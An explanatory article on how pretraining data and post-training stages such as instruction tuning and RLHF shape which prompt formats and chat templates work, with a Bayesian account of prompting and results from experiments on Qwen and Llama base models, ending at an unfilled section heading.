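# How pretraining data and instruction tuning together determine which prompt formats work

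## Base models, tuned models and prompt formats

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. The same request can be presented in many ways. A question can stand alone, follow the label "Question:", come after five solved examples, or sit between markers that separate speakers. The prompt format is how a request is presented, as distinct from what it asks for. It includes the layout, separators, labels, wording of the instruction and any examples, and it can determine whether a model does a task at all.

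Developers train language models in two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict a huge body of text, much of it from the web. Post-training is all the training after that, and its main purpose is to make the model answer requests. A base model has had only pretraining, while a tuned model has had both stages.

Given only the question "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany? What is the capital of Italy?", while a tuned model replies that the capital is Paris. Lambert (2026) uses this illustration to introduce post-training in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* includes a real sample from January 2022, in which the prompt asked for the moon landing to be explained to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3, OpenAI's base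 model of the time, wrote four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3, began an explanation. Fortune (2022) reported the base model's behaviour as a problem with the only product OpenAI then sold.

A base model may still produce the right answer. Lambert prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model immediately writes "George W. Bush", but then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by tuning Llama 3.1, gives the president's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

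### Next-token prediction

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In GPT-3 a token averages about 0.7 of a word, according to Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced the model. During pretraining the model assigns, at each position in a document, a probability to every possible next token. Training pushes down a quantity called the loss:

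L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over every token xₜ in the text, so the loss is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens that came next. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a longer continuation, and the probabilities of all possible continuations make up the learned distribution. To generate text, software picks the next token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt and repeats until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches the length limit.

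Nothing in the pretraining loss favours a helpful reply. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that the training documents include tutorials, forum threads and transcripts, some with direct answers and others with unfinished questions or quoted mistakes. On its own, "What is the capital of France?" could easily be a line from a quiz, where the next line is often another question. With "Question:" before it and "Answer:" after it, the text matches a common pattern that a base model may well complete with "Paris". The labels change what kind of document the prompt looks like without adding any information about France.

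This works less well as requests become more specific. Raschka gives the example of asking for a JSON object (JSON is a standard format for structured data) with one exact key and no additional text. The pretraining data may contain examples like this, but the pretraining loss has no special penalty for ignoring a constraint.

### The stages of post-training

Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, which is supervised training on pairs of a request and a good response. It uses the loss above, but sums only over the tokens of the response. The request stays in the input as context, but the model isn't trained to predict it. Training raises the probability of an answer when the text so far is a request in the training format. People wrote many of the early responses. Lambert reports that large synthetic datasets, generated by other models, now work best on most tasks, and Tülu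 3 used about a million examples. Restricting the loss to responses is routine enough that Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* supplies ready-made versions of many model families' formats with the assistant's text marked for this purpose.

One consequence may be that tuned models are poor at writing the user's part. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) had models generate the user's next message and found that Qwen3.5 models mostly repeated the original prompt word for word (78.5%, as labeled by a judge model), while gpt-oss models tended to restate their own answer in the user's turn. These results fit with training on responses alone but don't prove the link, since the models also went through a good deal of other training.

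Preference training comes next. Its data are comparisons, in which people, or a model of their judgements, choose the better of several responses to one request. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, which gives each response a score r. The probability that a judge prefers response A to response B is then σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They then train the language model to maximise

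E[r] − β · KL(current model ‖ starting model)

The first term is the average score of the model's responses. The second, weighted by β, penalizes the model for moving away from the probabilities it had when this stage began. Preference training therefore tends to shift probability among responses the model could already plausibly produce, and Lambert describes its effect as largely stylistic.

The newest stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, mainly mathematics and code. It raises the probability of outputs that pass the check, which in recent models often include long written reasoning before the answer. Tülu 3 used only about 10,000 prompts for this stage. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took 147,000 GPU-hours for this kind of training, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. The stage's share of training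 compute has grown since then, and the order of stages now varies between developers.

Researchers disagree about how much tuning adds to what a model learns in pretraining. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, reasoning that this training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Lambert discusses the stronger "superficial alignment hypothesis" that knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining and tuning only teaches the model which formats to use with people. Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model's style a great deal, but rejects the hypothesis because reinforcement learning on mathematics can raise a base model's scores across a range of reasoning tests. The dispute matters less for prompt formats, because on either view tuning changes which text the model produces by default after a given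 prompt.

### How a chat template works

A chat model receives the conversation as a single sequence of tokens, which it continues, although the user sees separate messages. *Chat templates*, documentation from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, presents this as the main thing to understand about chat models. The chat template is the fixed set of markers that turns the messages into that sequence. Each message has a role, usually user, assistant (the model's side) or system. The system message, or system prompt, is text that a developer or provider places before the conversation to set the model's task and behaviour.

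Lambert works through an example in which the system prompt describes a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate, a simple case of a role description, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The person sees the question and then an answer. In a template derived from ChatML, a format that OpenAI created, the sequence behind them looks like this:

| Order | Tokens in the sequence | Source |
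|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start-of-message marker and the word "system" | Template |
| 2 | The description of the pirate chatbot | Developer |
| 3 | End-of-turn marker | Template |
| 4 | Start-of-message marker and the word "user" | Template |
| 5 | The question about helicopters | User |
| 6 | End-of-turn marker | Template |
| 7 | Start-of-message marker and the word "assistant" | Template |
| 8 | The reply | Model |
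| 9 | End-of-turn marker | Model |

The seventh item makes a reply the likely continuation. The model generates the ninth itself, because the responses in its training data ended with it, and the software stops generation when it appears. If the user writes again, the template appends the new message and opens another assistant turn.

A developer can also prefill the reply, which means supplying its first words and omitting the end-of-turn marker so that the model continues from there. A reply that opens with the first characters of a JSON object will probably continue as one. Templates for reasoning models also have a block for reasoning. In the Qwen3 example in Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us*, this block is empty and comes straight after the assistant marker, so the model has only the visible answer left to write.

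Chat models have no single standard prompt format, even when they share a base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B both come from Mistral-7B, but Mistral-7B-Instruct puts instruction tags around the user's messages, while Zephyr-7B puts a role marker before each speaker's message. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023) explains that a common format would have been an excellent idea but came too late, because developers had already trained important models on different formats.

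### When the template does not match the training

A developer who picks the wrong template, or assembles the text by hand and misses a marker, gives a tuned model input that its tuning did not cover. Without the marker that opens the assistant's message, the text still counts as the user's message, and the model may extend it instead of replying. With the wrong end-of-turn marker, the model may fail to stop, then write the user's next message and answer that as well. Wrong role markers can lead it to echo the user. Sebastian Raschka lists these faults along with ignored system messages and role markers that leak into the reply. Some causes, such as a duplicated start token or a stray space, are hard to spot because the prompt looks almost normal to a person.

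No error message appears in any of these cases. Hugging Face warned in 2023 of "severe, silent performance degradation" but gave no measurements, and Raschka notes that a model can still answer when the format is mismatched, especially if the request is simple.

Evidence from training runs partly supports the warning. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a study of factual knowledge in language models, first trained tuned models further on sentences without a chat template. The models became much worse at following instructions, so the study wrapped every sentence as a user message instead. However, that training damaged the models' weights, while prompting a model with the wrong template doesn't change them.

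Two other results from 2026 go against the rule of matching the training format. *CaLLM* (2026) compared Gemma 3's own chat format with the template of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. On one set of eight tasks, the Alpaca template did at least as well on every task, with a mean score of 0.31 against 0.21. On a second set, the two were about level (0.34 against 0.35). *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) gave six models 200 mathematics questions, each with one worked example in the prompt, and applying the chat template lowered accuracy on all six. Such results count against matching only if the model is tuned, because a base model has no trained format to match. They may also depend on the task. The largest drops in *CaLLM* came on tasks that need structured output, and a worked example already gives a model a pattern to continue. The training format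 remains the sensible default for a tuned model, but it is worth testing the alternative on a narrow task that can be scored reliably.

### From examples to plain instructions

GPT-3, released in 2020, was a base model with 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues specified tasks entirely through its prompt. A few-shot prompt contained worked examples before the real question, typically 10 to 100 of them, and a zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction. On the trivia test TriviaQA, the model scored 64.3% zero-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Its users learned to write the opening of a document that the model would continue. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give schematic examples, such as a numbered list of baby names that breaks off at the third item, or a passage followed by "I summarized the above as:". In 2021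 researchers began to train models on plain instructions. Wei and Bosma (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tuned FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model, on more than 60 datasets rephrased as instructions, and it beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports similar training for the T0 model and found that including many different prompts helped. InstructGPT followed in 2022, trained with about 13,000 prompts for instruction tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. To start the process, Ouyang and colleagues had to ask contractors to write instructions, because GPT-3's users seldom sent any.

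A prompt format that works on one model can fail on another because of differences in pretraining or post-training. Researchers had prompted GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, with the first sentence of a news story to get an article. GPT-3's training data gave much less weight to news, and Brown and colleagues found that the model often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies to it. They fixed this by putting three complete articles before the new headline. Post-training explains why Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B need different markers in their prompts, even though they share a base model. Researchers use the term prompt sensitivity for how much a model's results change when the format changes but the task stays the same. Two models usually differ in both pretraining and post-training, so a measured change in results cannot by itself show which stage is responsible.

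## Theory: a prompt as evidence about what kind of text comes next

A base model can't tell whether "What is the capital of France?" comes from a quiz, a forum or a textbook, and each would continue differently. One theory of why formats matter treats the prompt as evidence about the source. In symbols:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|x, z) · p(z|x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a possible continuation and z is a type of document. The term p(y|x, z) is the probability of the continuation if the document is of type z, and p(z|x) is the weight on that type once the model has read the prompt. The sum runs over all types. Bayes' rule gives the weights:

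p(z|x) ∝ p(x|z) · p(z)

The prior, p(z), is how common the type is in the training data. The likelihood, p(x|z), is how often a document of that type would contain the text of the prompt. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get the weights, we multiply the prior by the likelihood for each type, then divide each product by the sum of all the products so that the weights add up to 1.

On this account, a format works by shifting probability towards types of document in which the wanted answer is likely to come next. It can't supply missing knowledge, because no such shift will help if the answer is improbable in every type of document. The variable z can represent the character who is speaking as well as the genre, so the theory also covers role descriptions.

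The first equation holds for any way of sorting documents into types, by the rules of probability. The substantive claim is that a trained model's predictions come close to what the equations give. There is good reason to expect this, because the pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those in the data, and the data are a mixture of many sources. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the result as "amortized" inference. The model learns the rule once, during training, and then reuses it on every prompt without working through Bayes' rule explicitly. The same work notes the drawback that the model inherits whatever assumptions the training mixture contains.

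### A worked example

The numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose a bare question could come from only three types of document: forum threads and answer keys, which always give the answer, and lists of questions, which never do. The "Q: … A:" layout is common in answer keys and rare in lists of questions.

| Document type | Answer follows? | Prior | Likelihood of the layout | Prior × likelihood | Weight given the layout |
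|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of questions | No | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 8.5% |
| Forum thread | Yes | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 21.1% |
| Answer key | Yes | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 70.4% |

The bare question has a 0.3 + 0.1, or 40%, chance of being followed by an answer. Adding the layout raises that chance to about 92%, because the text now most likely comes from an answer key.

If tuning moves the priors to 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49, the bare question already gets an answer 98% of the time, and the layout adds only about 2 points. The layout still raises the odds of an answer from 49 to 1 to roughly 1,350 to 1, but the percentage has almost no room to rise. A small measured benefit from a format therefore doesn't prove that a tuned model has stopped responding to it, because the model may already be near the ceiling on that task.

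### How preference training reweights the starting model

Changing the priors by hand is a crude picture of tuning. For preference training there is an exact result. This stage maximises the average reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the distribution that does this best:

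π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability for a response, π*(y|x) is the best achievable model's, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert derives the formula by writing the KL divergence as the average of log(π/π₀) over the model's own responses, which makes the whole objective the average of r − β log(π/π₀). Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise, the average of log(π/π₀) − r/β. Apart from a constant, that quantity is the KL divergence between π and the distribution on the right-hand side of the formula. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best π is that distribution.

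Korbak and colleagues read this as another application of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The formula multiplies the starting model's probabilities. If one behaviour has a reward advantage of 4β over the alternatives, its odds rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. A behaviour that the starting model showed 40% of the time rises to about 97%, while one that it showed 0.1% of the time reaches only about 5%. Raising the rarer behaviour to 97% would take a reward advantage of about 10.5β.

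The starting distribution also matters when two responses have equal rewards. The ratio of their probabilities stays the same, so habits that nobody rewarded or penalized persist.

Prompt formats enter through π₀(y|x), because the starting model's probabilities depend on the prompt. Take a format that multiplies the odds of a behaviour by about 16, as the "Q: … A:" layout did for the base model in the worked example, and assume that the reward doesn't depend on the format:

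| Behaviour | Stage | Plain prompt | Prompt with the helpful format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Before preference training | 40% | 92% |
| Common | After | 97% | 99.8% |
| Rare | Before preference training | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Rare | After | 5% | 47% |

Preference training makes the format nearly irrelevant for the common behaviour, but makes it matter far more for the rare one, because the reward has made the rare behaviour likely enough for the right format to elicit it, but not likely enough to be the default. If the theory is right, tuning makes formats matter less for some behaviours and more for others, and averages over many tasks can hide this.

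All of this depends on the penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that without it the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, and the starting distribution no longer affects the result. They cite studies of tasks from translation to code generation in which maximising reward alone made outputs less fluent and less varied. Weakening the penalty has a milder form of this effect. Halving β turns an advantage of 4β into one of 8β, which raises the rare behaviour from its starting probability of 0.1% to about 75%.

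The formula doesn't describe instruction tuning, where the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the training responses, however improbable they were before tuning. Lambert notes that preference training usually starts from the instruction-tuned model, so the formula uses the base model's probabilities only after instruction tuning has changed them. A behaviour that was very rare in the base model may no longer be rare when preference training begins.

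Training also rarely reaches the optimum. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and note that there may be no setting of the network's weights that represents the target. They also concede that their account doesn't explain some regularities in RLHF experiments, such as how reward grows as the model moves away from its starting point. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. In that case the final probabilities depend on when the developers stopped, as well as on r and β. Rare behaviours are also harder to reinforce, because reinforcement learning works on responses that the model itself generates, and a behaviour with a probability of 0.1% seldom appears among them.

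The reward is only a learned approximation of what people want. Lambert describes an experiment that split preference data in half and fit a reward model to each half, one for training and one for testing. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the training reward model stopped carrying over to the test one. The formula is therefore more useful for judging the direction of change and which behaviours are hard to reach than for forecasting a particular model's percentages.

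### Training models on documents of known types

The clearest support for the theory comes from small artificial training sets, because nobody can list the document types in a web-scale one. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) try to explain why few-shot prompts work. Their example is a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish". Pretraining text contains many short biographies that go from name to nationality to occupation, but few documents like this prompt, in which another name follows "German" where a biography would give an occupation. The joins between examples are therefore misleading evidence about the type of text, even though each example is good evidence.

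Xie and colleagues model this situation mathematically. To generate a document, they first draw a "concept" θ, which plays the part of the document type. The concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a simple generator that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. A few-shot prompt strings together n examples from one concept, θ*, with a separator between them. As n grows, the weight on a rival concept θ, relative to θ*, behaves like exp(n · r), where r is now the average log-likelihood ratio between the two (not a reward). If r is negative, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially. They prove that the model's prediction becomes the best possible one in the limit if every rival θ satisfies this condition:

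Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side adds up how much each token in an example helps distinguish the two concepts. The right side is the error caused by the unnatural way examples start and join. Few-shot prompting works when the left side is larger than the right.

The proof assumes that the separator isn't much more likely under one concept than another, and Xie and colleagues warn that a badly chosen separator could look like part of the input. A line break is a reasonable choice because it appears in almost every kind of text. Longer examples also help because the inputs, as well as the answers, are evidence about the concept.

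Xie and colleagues then tested the idea on GINC, an artificial dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. Small models trained on it became more accurate with more and longer examples in the prompt. Extra examples did not help when the model was trained on a single concept. They also did not help when the training data had random transitions between tokens, even though the model then saw every possible token pair, or when the prompts came from concepts outside the training data. These comparisons are the strongest part of the paper, because the effect disappears when the proposed cause is removed.

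GINC also reproduced some awkward behaviour of large models. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In one setting, accuracy was higher with no examples than with a few, and it recovered only as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unfamiliar format itself lowers accuracy at first. The theory does not explain why a 16-layer transformer was more accurate on prompts than a 12-layer one (85% against 81%) when both had the same pretraining loss. The theorem concerns an ideal predictor with unlimited examples and, as *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

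### Why the best prompt can look odd

Even if a prompt is evidence about what text comes next, a typical sample of the text you want can be far from the best prompt. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) show this using sequences of ones and zeros, where they could compute the ideal Bayesian predictor exactly and search every possible prompt up to 15 tokens long. They also trained small neural networks on the same sequences.

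In the simplest case, each training sequence comes from one of two equally common coins. One coin gives a one 20% of the time and the other 70%. The task is to find a prompt that makes the model predict like the 70% coin. A typical ten-token sequence from that coin has seven ones and three zeros, but the best prompt is ten ones, which the coin would produce less than 3% of the time. Each one multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% coin by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, while each zero multiplies them by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. Seven ones and three zeros therefore give odds of about 340 to 1, and ten ones give about 276,000 to 1.

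The best prompt therefore depends on which alternatives the model has to rule out, and those depend on the pretraining data. When Wenliang and colleagues trained on coins of every bias, all equally common, the best prompt for a 70% coin contained about 70% ones, provided the prompt and the sequences to be predicted were long enough. When some biases were more common than others, the best proportion moved away from 70%. In the simplest case, with only two training coins, neither was a 60% coin. The share of ones in the best prompt for a 60% coin then had no apparent relation to 60%, and the prompt's length changed abruptly with the set-up.

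A behaviour can therefore be hard to prompt even when it is present in the training data. The 70% coin produced half of all the training sequences, but its best prompt still looks wrong to anyone who doesn't know about the 20% coin. Users of real models usually lack this kind of knowledge, because developers seldom publish the composition of their pretraining data. Wenliang and colleagues suggest that developers should release at least some of this information to help people write prompts.

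The coin example exaggerates the practical harm of using a natural prompt, though. At odds of 340 to 1, the natural prompt already puts 99.7% of the weight on the right coin, and Wenliang and colleagues found many prompts that did almost as well as the best one. A second experiment, more worrying for ordinary practice, used a two-armed bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payout rates. The training data mixed players ranging from random to expert. Each prompt showed eight moves with their results, and the model then played 300 moves of a new game. Expert demonstrations led to lower winnings than the best prompts, in which the player explored little and mostly chose the better machine. The best prompts showed an easy game with a large gap between the machines' payout rates, probably because a skilled player is easiest to tell from a random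 one in such a game. Expert demonstrations had to be four times as long to work as well as these prompts.

Wenliang and colleagues also experimented with language. They took versions of GPT-2 and Gemma 3 without instruction tuning, trained them further on film reviews, and searched for short prompts that made positive or negative reviews most probable. On Gemma 3 the best prompts made sense, such as "An easy 10 out of 10." for positive reviews. On GPT-2, "Already forgetting about it." was among the best prompts for both positive and negative reviews. It took about 1,700 reviews to have a 50% chance of identifying the best prompt, but studies of automatic prompt search typically use around 200, so an odd prompt may come out on top partly by luck. These tests measured how probable a prompt made existing reviews, not how well it got a chatbot to follow a request.

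A user can also ask a tuned model directly for a sequence with 70% ones. Wenliang and colleagues' theory doesn't cover post-training, but they suggest that instruction tuning may even out the weights on different kinds of text and so remove some of the bias from pretraining. Their coin results fit this idea, since the intuitive prompt was the best one when all coin biases were equally common, but they did not test the idea on a tuned model.

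### How closely real models follow Bayes' rule

Real models depart measurably from exact Bayesian prediction. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests a property that any Bayesian predictor must have when the order of the data carries no information. If a model has seen 50 results and generates more itself before predicting another, its prediction should stay the same on average, because the results it generated give it no new information. Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple artificial data. The property held over short generated runs, but the predictions drifted over longer ones. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

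That conclusion holds for an exact version of the theory, but it is weaker evidence against the looser claim that cues in a prompt shift a model towards some kinds of text. In most writing the order of sentences carries information, so it makes some sense for a model trained on text to treat the order of a sequence of results as meaningful.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of the size of this gap in base models. It compares how far a piece of evidence should move a model's probabilities with how far it did. In one case, the evidence was that a speaker prefers authors who are social observers, and the two possibilities were that the speaker's favourite author was William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. Imran and colleagues calculated the expected shift from the probability the model itself gave the evidence for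 each author. They list full figures for ten models from five families, with up to about 15 billion parameters. In these models, the shift went in the right direction in 64% to 76% of cases. Larger models matched the expected shifts better, but in every model the observed change in log-odds was only about 0.3 to 0.5 of the expected change, and Imran and colleagues could not fully explain why.

A shortfall this large would matter for prompt formats. In the worked example, the "Q: … A:" layout should raise the chance of an answer from 40% to 92%. A model that made 0.46 of the expected update, as Llama 3.1 8B did on average, would reach only about 70%. This estimate is rough because Imran and colleagues tested statements about people and things, and a familiar layout may be a stronger or weaker cue. Today's largest models are also far bigger than any they tested.

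Newer models can do much better when they can work through a calculation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update without written reasoning, but come close to the correct answer, even on hard problems, when they can reason and run code. However, this result concerns beliefs that models were asked to state as explicit probabilities. A prompt's layout affects the model's next-token probabilities before any such calculation begins, so skill at stating probabilities doesn't show that the model weighs the cues in a prompt correctly.

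A more basic difficulty with the theory is that document types can't be observed. Supporters can say that a successful format resembles documents in which answers follow and a failed one resembles some other kind, so with enough freedom to invent types, the theory can fit any result. Xie and colleagues avoided the problem by building the types themselves. Wenliang and colleagues say that a proper check on language models would require pretraining them on data with controlled sources. For existing models, the nearest substitute is to measure what the pretraining text contains before testing which formats work.

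## Experiments on base models: do formats work when they resemble the pretraining text?

If a format works because it resembles pretraining text in which an answer comes next, base models with different pretraining text should need different formats. Researchers can test this with little compute by keeping the same model and changing the prompt. This can show that the format affects the results, but they then have to guess from the model's behaviour what its pretraining text contained. Changing that text and retraining the model would show the cause, but would take far more compute.

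In 2025, choosing a prompt format for base models became a practical problem. DeepSeek had built a reasoning model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to a base model without instruction tuning it first. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses, so anyone who wanted to repeat DeepSeek's result needed a base model that could solve problems and a prompt that got it to answer.

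### Which base models answer a bare question

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave six base models 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Three of the models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, two from DeepSeek and one, Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta. Each model saw the questions in three formats:

- **No template.** The prompt is the question and nothing else.
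- **R1 template.** A few sentences of plain English describe a conversation in which a User asks a question and an Assistant reasons about it before answering. The question follows, and the prompt breaks off just as the Assistant starts to reason.
- **Qwen-Math template.** Chat markers surround the question, and a system message asks for step-by-step reasoning with the final answer in a box.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged whether each response tried to answer the question, even if badly, or only continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template than without a template. The Qwen2.5 models answered most often without a template, at a rate of 100%. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answer rate without a template, so Liu and colleagues called it a nearly pure base model.

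The Bayesian account would predict the Llama and DeepSeek results. The R1 template reads like a transcript that stops at the Assistant's turn, so a reply is the likely continuation. Qwen's behaviour is harder to explain, because a bare question has no cue that a reply comes next.

Answering a question is not the same as getting it right, so Liu and colleagues also scored two Qwen2.5-Math models, which had extra mathematical pretraining, on five mathematics benchmarks:

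| Prompt | 1.5B model, average (%) | 7B model, average (%) | 7B model, MATH500 only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 26.5 | 50.6 |
| Four solved examples | 19.7 | 23.8 | 61.6 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Prompting with four solved examples is a traditional way to test a base model, but the bare question beat it by 60% to 70% on average. The averages are a little rough because they give AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the same weight as MATH500, which has 500. On MATH500 alone, the solved examples did better than the Qwen-Math template, but the bare question still did best.

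The R1 template helped Llama and DeepSeek models answer questions, but it reduced the 7B Qwen model's average score to zero. So no format works well for base models in general, even on the same task.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the pretraining text is the cause. Qwen2.5-Math's developers included question-and-answer pairs from chat data in pretraining, and Liu and colleagues suspect that they joined each question directly to its answer as plain text. If so, a bare question would match what came before an answer in training, and any template would make the prompt less familiar. The Qwen2.5 base models would also have already had something close to instruction tuning. This explanation fits the scores well, but it remains a hypothesis because Liu and colleagues inferred the layout of the text from the model's behaviour.

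### Had the model already seen the test?

A bare question may also match a web page in the training data that contains that exact question. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for this by cutting test problems short and having base models continue them. In one example, given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then solved it correctly. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question about divisors, with five answer options.

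Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the correct answer 53.6% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% of the problems word for word and answered 2.4% correctly. Llama's low accuracy means little, since it got only 1.6% right even with the whole question and no template, but the gap in word-for-word completion is hard to explain without memorization. On a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems exactly and answered 2% correctly. The newer Qwen3 base models had also memorized parts of MATH500, with Qwen3-14B-Base completing 43.6% of the problems exactly from the first 60%.

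This is still an inference from behaviour, but a strong one, because a model is very unlikely to guess the exact wording of half the problems in a test it has never seen.

The finding supports part of the hypothesis about question-and-answer text. Qwen often continued a question with a coherent solution, and Wu and colleagues infer from this that its training text included problems with their solutions. However, the finding also suggests a less impressive explanation for the high scores, that a bare question lets the model recall a stored solution. Adding the official chat template disrupted this recall. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given only 60% of each MATH500 problem, the template cut its accuracy from 53.6% to 20.2%, a much steeper fall than on complete problems (72.2% to 50.6%).

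If recall were the whole explanation, the bare question should lose its advantage on problems the model hasn't seen. Wu and colleagues didn't set out to test this, but their detailed results let us check. The table gives the average accuracy over 16 sampled answers to each full problem. Neither model could complete any AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench problem word for word from its first 60%.

| Benchmark | Base model | Question alone (%) | Chat template (%) |
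|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.5 | 48.8 |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.2 | 38.2 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| LiveMathBench | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.5 | 5.8 |
| LiveMathBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.8 | 5.0 |

The bare question scored higher every time, so leaked test problems probably explain some of the gap on MATH500 but not why the models do better without the template. The evidence from the newer tests is weak because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and LiveMathBench has 100, and both were very hard for these models. When Wu and colleagues had the models always pick the most probable next token instead of sampling, Qwen2.5-7B solved one more AIME 2025 problem with the template than without it. The tuned versions of both models scored almost the same on MATH500 with and without the template, so the large effect is specific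 to the base models.

### Comparisons with other models and prompts

The same pattern appears in a larger model. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-32B, a general-purpose base model, with a bare question and two Qwen chat templates. On MATH500 it scored 70.1% with the bare question and 46.8% and 41.7% with the templates. On AIME 2024 the scores, in the same order, were 16.8%, 4.7% and 5.8%. The exception was GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, where the bare question and one template tied at 34.9% and the other template scored 32.3%. This could be because the joined question-and-answer text was mostly mathematical, or because a list of answer options is enough of a cue that the rest of the format matters less.

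Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*. They tested two Qwen2.5 base models on MATH500 in English and ten other languages. The template from Qwen's instruction-tuned models gave the best average for both. It also gave the best results on the English questions, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 56.6% with this template, 43.4% with the Qwen-Math template and 37.8% with no template.

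The difference may come from an extra line in the prompt. Yang and colleagues added an instruction after each question telling the model which language to answer in. Without a template, the model saw a question followed by a request, which is less likely to appear in a collection of problems and solutions than a question on its own. The scores are consistent with this explanation. Without a template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 68.5% on English questions in the tests by Wu and colleagues, about 31 points more than in those by Yang and colleagues. With a Qwen mathematics template, its scores were much closer (48.8% and 43.4%). But the two groups also used different sampling settings, and for Qwen2.5-7B the template scores differed considerably as well. Repeating the comparison without the language instruction would test the explanation properly.

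If the explanation is right, adding one reasonable instruction to the bare question may remove its advantage. The user would then do better with a chat template, even on a model that was never trained to follow one. "No template" is therefore a poor general rule for Qwen2.5, though it seems to work for mathematics problems written exactly as they would appear in a problem collection.

### Reinforcement learning with a mismatched template

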